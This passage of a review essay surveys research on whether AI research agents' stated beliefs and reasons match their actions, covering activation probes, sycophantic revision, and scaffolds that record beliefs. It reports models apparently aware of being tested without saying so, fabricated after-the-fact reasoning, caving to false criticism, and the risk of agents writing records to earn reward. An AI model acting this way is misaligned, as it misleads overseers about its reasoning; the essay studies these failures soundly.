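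Okcu and colleagues also define a measure of how well actions fit beliefs. They use probes to estimate where the agent takes itself to be, and infer from its past moves how much it values each state. The belief-action gap is

gap = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the action taken).

Suppose the probes give a 70 per cent chance that the agent believes it is in one cell and a 30 per cent chance that it believes it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.4. Moving left is worth 1 from either. If the agent moves left, the gap between the expected values of the better move and the one it chose is 0.4.

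On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes read the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But after reasoning, the model of the agent's values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap must therefore come from error in these estimates.

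The same experiments provide evidence that written reasoning affects the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one map along with reasoning written for a different decision, it put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the action that fitted that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 on the action it had originally chosen for the map. Adding a sentence that declared the model's second-favourite action correct changed its choice every time its preference for its favourite was below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that preference was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases. The model may partly have been repeating the last action it read about, but its choice clearly depended on the text.

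None of these rates should carry over to a research agent. The experiment used one small model on one fixed map, with predictable moves and no memory of earlier steps. A research agent keeps meeting new evidence, so changes in its beliefs should explain more of what it does. The method carries over better, since researchers can cut off any agent's reasoning and ask what it would do next. The finding that an agent may state a fact correctly and then act against it also carries over better. In three cases, the model reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into it, much as the agent in the ester run ruled out a structure and then submitted it.

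### Reading beliefs from internal activity

When a model's statements and actions disagree, its activations may show what it was relying on. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured this with questions that set a known fact against a false claim. One prompt cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as saying that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. The researchers copied the model's activations into a second run, where the model had to put them into words, and counted how often "Paris" or "New York" appeared. Averaging over all layers and positions gives each answer a dominance score between 0 and 1.

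In Google's Gemma-3 27B, correct answers such as "Paris" led by 0.45 in the model's internal scores when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt asserted a false answer, the false answer led by 0.35. Its lead was 0.40 when the claim was attributed to an encyclopaedia but only 0.22 when it was attributed to an anonymous Reddit post, so the model's internal state responded to how reliable the source was. Amplifying one of the competing answers inside the tested models steered the final answer towards it 67 to 85 per cent of the time, so the scores also reflect something that affects the outcome.

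Okcu and colleagues had much less success editing activations. Their targeted edits produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as random edits of the same size. They used a different model, task and kind of edit, and they point out that an edit can fail even if the model uses the information.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. It uses three copies of the model. The first processes text as usual, the second turns one of the first copy's activations into a written explanation, and the third tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a good explanation should contain what the activation contained.

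On 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, the tool indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations. It was 16 per cent in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned in its reasoning that it suspected a test. If an agent behaves more carefully because it thinks someone is grading it, its trace may not contain that reason.

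The translations can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. Some explanations mention phrases that never occurred in the text the model was processing. Those mistakes are easy to catch by checking the text, but a false claim about what the model was thinking would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single sentences, and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods.

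*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that common ways of analysing neural networks, including probes, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

Editing the translation and observing what the model does next is a better test of the translation than judging whether it sounds right. In *VERS* (2026), researchers took points where a model was reasoning without hesitation, edited the translated explanation to express doubt, and added the corresponding change to the model's activations. The next paragraph then opened with doubt 35.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent with no change and 6.5 per cent with a random change of the same size. At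 points where the model was about to write "Wait", the opposite edit reduced doubt from 96.5 to 74.2 per cent. The translated words therefore correspond to something that affects the model's next step, though the model still expressed doubt in most cases where the edit favoured continuing.

By December 2026 Anthropic had built some of its production monitors on tools of this kind. Lindsey describes translating activations into text as tractable, whereas fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But he doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can therefore help find research agent runs that deserve a closer look, but they can't confirm on their own why an agent dropped a hypothesis.

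### When the agent doesn't notice a change

An agent cannot report a revision it has not detected, and revisions can build up gradually as its history grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, had them spend time on an activity, and then asked the same questions again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. These are the shares of answers and choices that changed:

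| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, tool choice | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten rounds of persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading long texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Its own web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The striking 54.7 per cent figure comes from moral dilemmas and safety questions on which models from different companies often disagree, and another model argued the opposite side. The last two rows use political questions, so differences between the rows may not be due to the activity alone. Still, web research is the activity closest to what a research agent does, and GPT-5's stated positions barely changed in that test.

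The model's tool choices changed more often, in 9.9 per cent of cases. If a model acts on a new position while still stating the old one, its statements don't reveal the shift. The share of the 9.9 per cent that reflects such a shift depends on how often the model would pick a different tool with nothing new in its history.

Comparing a model's answers before and after shows that they changed, but not whether the model would have reported the change. Often it couldn't have, because an agent whose history doesn't include its earlier answer has nothing to compare the new one with. This is a reason to have agents write down their beliefs.

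Models sometimes fail to report information that is present in their activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a pattern associated with pain to a model's activations. The pattern changed what the model did, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They asked about it in many ways, including while the pattern was active, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the same model could name the state without error.

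An artificial pain signal differs from a revised hypothesis, and the model may have failed to report the signal partly because training teaches models not to claim feelings. But the model's success after training shows that the model could use the information. An agent's denial that anything influenced it is therefore weak evidence that nothing did.

### When it gives the wrong reason

If a user objects to a result and attaches new data, an agent that changes its answer may be responding to the data, the objection, or both. *BeliefScope* (2026) separates these causes by varying evidence and pressure independently in matched versions of the same question. The agent's explanation is not enough to separate them, because it can cite the evidence even when the pressure helped to produce the new answer.

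Pressure can have a large effect on models' answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models answered questions and then saw the answers of several peers. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had first given a different wrong answer switched to it 56.8 per cent of the time. When models wrote out their reasoning, they made fewer harmful changes but also fewer useful ones, since they tended to keep mistakes they had reasoned their way to.

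Giving weight to peers is sometimes right. If three independent peers are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their agreement multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7. If they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one opinion and multiplies the odds by about 2.3. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models kept following a wrong majority at a high rate if its members had credentials, a cue that people might also follow. Whether or not deferring was sensible, a faithful report would give the others' opinion as the reason.

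Pressure also affects agents doing technical work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five of Google's Gemini models review code patches and then sent them mistaken criticism. The models reversed a correct result in 8.9 to 28.4 per cent of cases, but almost never if they had written down their claims and evidence before seeing the criticism. A bare complaint lowered their confidence in correct and incorrect work equally, so they were treating it as evidence even though it didn't help them distinguish between the two.

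When wrongly criticised on very difficult academic questions, the strongest model in that group, Gemini 4.0 Argon, gave up only 7.5 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 70.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress over time, but it does show that language models vary in how readily they give in to users.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines 3,578 justifications from models that had changed their answers for the worse. The most common type was an argument about the subject matter, which an AI judge classed as after-the-fact rationalization. Some models appealed to other people or to a consensus when the prompt had mentioned neither. Those appeals are plainly false, but the judge's other labels are less certain, because the text of an argument doesn't show whether it came before or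 after the change. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96 per cent as similar as pairs that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. The high similarity suggests that much of the reasoning didn't determine the answer, but similarity is a crude measure, because two careful arguments can share almost all their wording and differ only in the weight given to one fact.

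Evidence from inside a model is harder to dismiss. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The written steps did not describe what the model had computed. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise in their activations. If such an agent writes that the others convinced it, that may be false, because its view may not have changed.

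A model can criticise its own reasoning and still judge poorly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models tried to tell which answer a teenager had written, learned the truth, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations referred to stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model's, and in those the researchers read, it was describing its own reasoning. When it judged the answers independently, without knowing who had written them, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. Its diagnosis may well have been correct, but it gave it only after learning the answer and had no memory between sessions, so the diagnosis could not improve its later judgements.

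### When the report is right

Models do sometimes report their internal states correctly, and researchers have ways to rule out lucky guesses. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection:

- It describes the internal state accurately.
- It would change if that state changed.
- The influence stays inside the model, so the model isn't just noticing something odd in its own earlier output.
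- It draws on a representation of the state itself, and does not simply turn the state into words.

The researchers tested this by altering a model's activations at different positions while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the alterations caused the changes in its reports. Someone who wants to rely on a research agent mainly needs the first two conditions. If an agent rereads its trace and correctly works out why it abandoned a hypothesis, its account is useful even though a psychologist might not call it introspection.

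In earlier experiments, Lindsey used a similar method, adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could often tell that something had happened and name the concept. It also shows that training can give small open models some of this ability, so developers may be able to fix a model's failure to report an internal state.

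Other tests come closer to measuring whether models know their own beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed models examples of their own dominance scores and asked them to predict the score for a new case. The models often did well above chance, and when the researchers amplified a belief, the predictions changed too. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge as mixed. For example, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's verdicts matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

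Stated reasons can also pass a direct test. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests a model that chooses between candidates and explains a rejection by naming a fact the candidate lacks. The researchers add that fact to the rejected candidate's profile and ask again. This changed the model's choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the reasons had some effect. A stricter comparison adds the same fact to a candidate the model never mentioned, because a good qualification makes almost anyone more attractive. The explanation is specific only if the fact matters more for the candidate the model named.

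The same approach would work for a research agent that names one result as its reason for dropping a hypothesis, since researchers can change that result and rerun the agent. They would need several reruns, because the agent's decision may also vary by chance.

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a system in which a program lets a chatbot admit an error only if a log records a change in its stored belief. This guarantees that every such admission corresponds to a real revision, but not that the new belief is true.

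## Experiments with agents that must record their beliefs

An agent can't report that it changed a belief if the earlier belief is no longer in its history. Some newer scaffolds therefore make the agent keep a *belief record*, a stored list of its hypotheses, the evidence attached to each, and every change of belief. Outsiders can then compare a revision with the evidence cited for it, and researchers can test whether agents that keep a record revise their beliefs better.

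### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

In July 2026 Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo proposed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. Their agents studied a computer model of the forces between atoms. They had to work out which crystal structure this model prefers for each compound in a family, and why. Under HEP, an agent proceeds as follows:

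1. It registers a hypothesis with a probability, a written reason for that probability, and an observation that the hypothesis predicts.
2. It runs tests with its ordinary tools, mostly simulations.
3. It attaches a result to the hypothesis as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and certifies that the test was adequate and the result valid.
4. It states a new probability and gives a reason. If it has not certified the result, the software stores the result but leaves the probability unchanged.
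5. It may declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test the hypothesis any further, it marks it as dormant and says why.

The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, as long as the originals already have evidence or a verdict.

The software adds every event to a log and never overwrites or deletes an entry. A hash, which is a short code computed from an entry's contents, links each entry to the one before it. If someone altered an old entry, the codes would no longer match. An agent therefore can't revise its history, though it can still record something false in the first place.

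Takahara and Mizoguchi compared HEP with an agent that makes a plan, carries it out and then plans again. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same simulation tools, and each ran three times. Of the planning agent's steps, 83 per cent were tests and 0 per cent were belief updates. With HEP, the step after a piece of evidence was a belief update 78 per cent of the time.

The planning agent's zero is partly due to how belief updates were counted. In the HEP runs, a step counted as an update whenever the agent used the protocol's tool to change a probability. The planning agent had no such tool and no instruction to state its beliefs, so it could score only by volunteering a belief in its text. The comparison shows that HEP gets agents to write down their beliefs, which planning alone does not. The planning agent may still have changed its mind without writing it down, and the comparison doesn't measure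 which agent gave better answers.

### Auditing the recorded changes

With a belief before and after a result, anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio that the agent implicitly used, by dividing the new odds by the old ones. In one of the paper's examples, a single piece of evidence lowered a belief from 0.35 to 0.16:

(0.16 / 0.84) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.19 / 0.54 ≈ 0.35.

So the agent treated the result as almost three times as probable if the hypothesis was false. Three more examples come from its work on double perovskites, crystals in which two kinds of metal atom can alternate in a regular pattern:

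| Hypothesis about what produces the pattern | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference in size or bonding can do it without a difference in charge | 0.45 | 0.83 | 6.0, over two tests |
| A textbook mechanism involving the metals' electrons | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| A refined version of that mechanism | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

These changes in belief are all plausible in size, but the record doesn't show whether the experiments justified them. HEP has the agent state what its hypothesis predicts, but not what it would expect to see if the hypothesis were wrong, and a likelihood ratio requires both.

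The rise from 0.45 to 0.83 could be too small or too large. If the two tests were equally strong and independent, the rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for each. That seems low for a hypothesis that says only that a difference in size or bonding *can* produce the pattern, since one clear case would nearly settle it. But if the second test largely repeated the first, the belief should have stopped at about 0.67. A chemist could learn more by running the same tests on compounds without the proposed cause and counting how often the pattern appears anyway.

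The beliefs about merged hypotheses look more doubtful. Agents gave new hypotheses an average starting probability of 0.35 and merged ones 0.81. A hypothesis that asserts everything its parents assert can't be more probable than the least probable of them. The final rule for one family of compounds had four parts and a recorded belief of 0.97. If the parts were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability above 0.99. Merging may have removed the doubtful parts, which would justify a higher figure. But a hypothesis that starts at 0.81 has already reached the threshold for a verdict of "supported".

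Takahara and Mizoguchi also report that no hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was ever overturned. They say that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses rigorously enough. If there were 15 such hypotheses, each independent and with a true probability of 0.8, about three should have been false, and the chance that none was is 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5 per cent. The real chance is higher because merged hypotheses aren't independent of their parents, but the pattern is still a reason to check the tests of high-probability hypotheses first.

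The agents tested the final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they had not yet examined, so the rules have some support besides the agents' stated beliefs. A count of right and wrong predictions would be better evidence for a rule than a stated belief of 0.97.

The agent also decides which results count. Under HEP, the agent in the ester run could still have blamed the simulator and refused to certify the mismatch. Its belief would not have changed, but the uncertified result would have remained in the record for a chemist to find. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that programs or a separate auditing agent could take over certification, starting with the existing logs.

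### Calculating the strength of evidence

Another option is to have a formula determine how much each result counts. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system called POPPER that does this. One agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis, and another carries out the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. The software converts the p-value into an e-value,

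*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent.

In their example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The published figures correspond to κ = 0.5:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
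|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity vary across tissues with that of related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Are rare variants of the gene linked to immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The published total can be reproduced only by counting the failed test as a p-value of 1, which halves the product. A failed test therefore weakens the agent's case, and the agent can't strengthen it by running more tests and leaving out the failures.

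The guarantee holds because, if there is no effect, each e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened in the earlier tests, and so does their product. A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 20 no more than 5 per cent of the time. That limit holds even if the agent decides after each result whether to continue. It applies to one hypothesis at a time, so an agent that tested 20 false hypotheses with POPPER could still accept up to one of them on average.

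The guarantee also requires that if the main hypothesis is false, none of the tested effects exists. This is doubtful in the example. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, so their activity could vary together across tissues even if neither affected the other. The language model that checks whether each test is relevant would have to detect this. The formula stops the agent from choosing how strong the evidence is, but a model still has to judge what follows from the hypothesis.

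POPPER assessed hypotheses about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, and took roughly a tenth of the time.

### Measuring beliefs by repeated questions

A scaffold can also measure a model's belief by asking the same question many times. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asks a model whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it a test result. The belief is the share of "true" answers after adding one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false". If 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the test, the belief is 9/12 = 0.75. The belief after the test pools both rounds, so if only 1 of 10 later answers is "true", it falls to 10/22 ≈ 0.45.

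AutoDiscovery counts a change in belief as a surprise if the belief crosses 0.5, and it concentrates its search on lines of enquiry that have produced surprises. The belief figure pools the model's answers from before and after it was shown the result, so it understates the change. The model now calls the hypothesis true only 10 per cent of the time.

On 21 data sets, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other methods with the same budget. People with advanced science degrees also found 67 per cent of the hypotheses surprising. When the search instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11 per cent. This suggests that measuring a change in a model's belief can be more informative than asking the model what it finds surprising.

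A search for surprises will also favour misleading results, since a faulty test that seems to contradict a familiar fact is surprising. Reviewers judged about 98 per cent of 175 experiments on one data set to be valid and correctly carried out, so coding errors probably explain few of the surprises. But valid tests can still give false results by chance, and AutoDiscovery tested up to 500 hypotheses per data set.

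The system also measured each new starting belief without taking its earlier findings into account. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* by first showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings. About 53 per cent of the original surprises disappeared, and they call these spurious. New surprises equal to 16 per cent of the original number appeared, because earlier findings had moved some beliefs away from the eventual result, so the total fell by about 37 per cent. Experts in neuroscience and social science gave a lower estimate, judging that earlier findings already pointed to 21 of 76 surprising hypotheses, or 28 per cent.

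Measuring the belief correctly didn't improve the search by itself. When Agarwal and colleagues rewarded the search for surprises relative to the updated beliefs, it found about as many as before. It found 30.6 per cent more surprises than the original search when they also made it skip hypotheses that earlier findings had already made likely or unlikely, remove near-duplicates and favour unfamiliar topics. In these experiments, GPT-4o ran the investigation and GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs, so the record describes what a second model would believe and can't show why the agent itself changed course.

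### Hypotheses that a program can run

Some scaffolds require each hypothesis to be a formula or program, so that software can compare it with the data. One example is EpiCompass, which Yu, Feng and colleagues released in November and describe in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). After each experiment, the software checks every recorded hypothesis against all the experiments so far and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The base model reads these labels and assigns the hypotheses degrees of belief that add up to 1. When the agent proposes a new hypothesis, the model generates four candidates and picks one. Before the agent submits its answer, it sees the whole record and can confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

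The agent can no longer overlook a conflict by not commenting on it. However, it still chooses the probabilities, and each is only relative to the other hypotheses on the list. One hypothesis can have a belief of 0.9 even if all of them are wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on NewtonBench, where agents experiment to discover deliberately altered laws of physics. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base model, EpiCompass recovered 60.9 per cent of the laws, compared with 46.6 per cent for a plain ReAct agent. In an analysis of 243 runs, the share in which the agent recognized conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent. If each agent had 243 independent runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction would run from near zero to about 12 percentage points. In relative terms, these failures to revise fell by about 40 per cent and failures to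 find the law by only about 27 per cent, so the improvement in revision seems to go beyond a general improvement in performance.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one after another. The other two benchmarks in this table ask agents to find the laws behind enzyme reactions and the motion of particles in simulated worlds:

| Version | Altered physical laws recovered | Enzyme laws recovered | Error in predicting motion |
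|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final check | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also without a choice of candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

Belief updates account for most of the gain on enzymes, about a quarter of the gain on physical laws and none of it on particle motion. On the simplest presentation of the physical laws, removing belief updates raised accuracy from 78.4 to 82.4 per cent. Most of the remaining gain comes from considering several candidates and having a last chance to reconsider. Removing the parts in a different order could change these shares.

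Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on the simulated worlds, EpiCompass reduced the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the average score for the written explanation fell from 0.539 to 0.506. That fall is small for 33 runs, and the number of runs with both an accurate prediction and a near-perfect explanation rose from two to five. Still, an equation with adjustable constants can fit the motion even if the agent has misunderstood what causes it, so anyone who needs the explanation should check it separately.

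*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent maintain about six competing structural causal models, each consisting of variables, arrows showing what affects what, and equations for each effect. The agent chooses an experiment for which the models make different predictions, and records those predictions before running it. After seeing the result, it writes down what each model got wrong, edits the model, and checks the new version against all the earlier data. It discards a revision that explains the latest result but contradicts an older one.

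In one simulated world, the agent first assumed that the force weakened in proportion to distance. This assumption overestimated the force at intermediate distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that made the force fade faster. By round 59 it had also corrected the remaining errors at very short distances and reached the true law. The agent made each revision in response to a particular failed prediction, and a reader can rerun the versions before and after the change to see whether it fixed the error.

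These records come closer than HEP's to containing what is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, because they include the rival hypotheses' predictions as well as the favoured one's. One weakness is that the base model also does the check against earlier data.

Zhao and colleagues report that, with GPT-5.5, the explanation score on the simulated worlds rose from 51.6 to 75.1 per cent and the prediction error fell about a hundredfold. The explanation score fell to 48.2 per cent, slightly below that of the plain agent, when they replaced the causal models with hypotheses in ordinary prose, and to 47.5 per cent when they replaced well-chosen experiments with random ones. Letting the agent rewrite its models freely, without the prescribed kinds of edit, lowered the score by only about four points. On this evidence, an agent benefits more from testable predictions and informative experiments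 than from a strict procedure for revising its models.

The recorded causal models also helped a different agent. Qwen3.6, a much weaker base model, scored 30.7 per cent by itself and 74.0 per cent with the causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed. The record therefore contained knowledge that others could examine and use without access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the record to the paper

A good record helps readers only if the paper agrees with it. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to ensure this. The system links each claim to a finding, each finding to an experiment, and each experiment to a hypothesis. A language model inspects the links. If it finds a faulty item, agents regenerate that item and everything that depends on it, and the software restores an earlier version if the repair makes things worse. The system writes the paper only when every claim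 it keeps has a complete chain of evidence.

Even so, only 37.9 per cent of the claims in its papers had traceable support in the run, compared with 27 per cent for the better of two rival systems. In its papers, 87.7 per cent of the numbers matched the execution records, compared with 96.2 per cent for one rival. Ren and colleagues point out that their count includes broad and implicit claims that are hard to trace, which would lower any system's score. But the writing agent may also add claims that aren't in the graph, or the inspecting model may approve weak links. The researchers didn't test the components separately, so it isn't clear which ones help.

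EviGraph is also badly suited to showing why an agent changed its mind. A finding can support a claim, but the graph has no link for a finding that contradicts one. When the evidence doesn't support a claim, an agent writes a new one. In the run that Ren and colleagues describe, the inspector objected that a hypothesis didn't address the stated gap in the literature, although the experiment testing it had already run successfully. Agents then replaced the hypothesis, the experiment, the finding and the claim. This may have produced a more coherent paper, but the final graph doesn't show that there was an earlier hypothesis. The earlier versions exist only as stored checkpoints.

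### Can a scaffold repair an agent's reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better scaffolds can't fix agents' reasoning, but neither of the scaffolds they tested kept a belief record. In EvoSCM's trials, GPT-5.4 with the scaffold scored 65.3 per cent for explanation, while the newer GPT-5.5 without it scored 51.6 per cent. On these tasks, adding the scaffold made more difference than switching to the newer model.

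Performance still depends heavily on the base model. On NewtonBench, a plain agent running Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 66.5 per cent of the laws, more than EpiCompass did with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Takahara and Mizoguchi ran HEP with weaker models, the average number of hypotheses per run fell from 14.7 with GPT-5.5 to 4.0 with GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi conclude that the scaffold determines whether the reasoning can be inspected, but that how well the agent uses the scaffold depends on the model.

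A scaffold that helps one model can harm another. In Yu and colleagues' enzyme tests, a version of POPPER raised accuracy from 64.2 to 75.3 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it from 87.7 to 70.4 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Estimates of how much the model and the scaffold each contribute depend heavily on the sample. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Among models and scaffolds that developers had tried in several combinations, the model accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the particular pairing for 5 per cent. Across all 166 runs, the shares are 53, 38 and 9 per cent. Neither set of figures measures what a scaffold designed for belief revision could achieve.

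The results from EpiCompass and EvoSCM fit Gogleva and colleagues' finding that models have trouble working out what a hypothesis predicts. If a hypothesis is a program, the software can calculate its predictions, which would explain why EvoSCM lost its whole advantage when the hypotheses were in prose. A scaffold can therefore correct some failures of revision without changing the base model, by doing part of the work that the model does badly.

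This evidence is enough to reject the strongest version of the claim against scaffolds, but it comes almost entirely from simulated worlds. Their laws fit in a few lines of code, experiments are easy to run, and the data contain little or no noise. A biologist's hypothesis about why a drug works in some patients and not in others is much harder to turn into a program. HEP can handle such a hypothesis because it accepts prose, but nobody has yet shown that HEP makes an agent's conclusions more accurate.

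### Training models on the process

Developers could also train base models to handle evidence better. Most training for agents rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported conclusion. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an object hidden under one of four cups. After lifting two cups and finding nothing, the agent writes that the object could be under either of the others. If it guesses anyway, it has a 50% chance of earning the full reward.

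The method relies on the simulator, which has the rules and can calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allows. In the cups example, lifting another cup scores close to zero, and guessing scores about −7 whether or not the guess is right. The agent also writes a line naming the answers it considers possible, but this line never affects the reward.

Before training, the models answered in 3 to 68 per cent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own recorded beliefs still included several possibilities. After training, they did so in 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of such turns. Having the scaffold reject an agent's first answer did not solve the problem, because the scaffold could not detect whether the evidence was sufficient.

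However, the trained agents' stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were no better than before. They succeeded more often because they waited for more evidence. So the training mainly reduced the gap between the agents' stated beliefs and their actions, which is the gap that Okcu and colleagues measured. This makes an agent's recorded beliefs a better guide to what it will do.

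The experiments used visual puzzles with exact observations and a known list of possible answers. Real research has no simulator that can calculate the correct belief after every step. Bisht and colleagues also point out that an investigation has several objectives and that the right reward changes as new information comes in.

Rewarding only final answers can also teach a model to use evidence in some settings. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines cases where a model's prior knowledge conflicts with its evidence. The base models hedged between the two, in line with their training data. After training with rewards for outcomes, they made definite choices and followed the evidence when they should have. In Sin and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, training on outcomes made the models worse on average.

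Where no simulator can supply the correct belief, another model can grade the agent's steps. *SCI-PRM* (2026) describes a model that scores each step of a solution to a scientific problem between 0 and 1, based partly on which tools the agent used and what they returned. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or as rewards in training. This works for problems without a known answer, but the training then depends on the accuracy of the grader, which may give high scores to reasoning just because it sounds careful.

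Belief records could become training data. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) trains models on the recorded histories of how hypotheses developed, and rewards the steps that are documented as having contributed to a good proposal. But if the reward depends on what the record contains, a model may learn to write records that earn credit, whether or not they describe what changed its belief. Sin and colleagues avoided this by calculating the reward from the evidence and the agent's next action.
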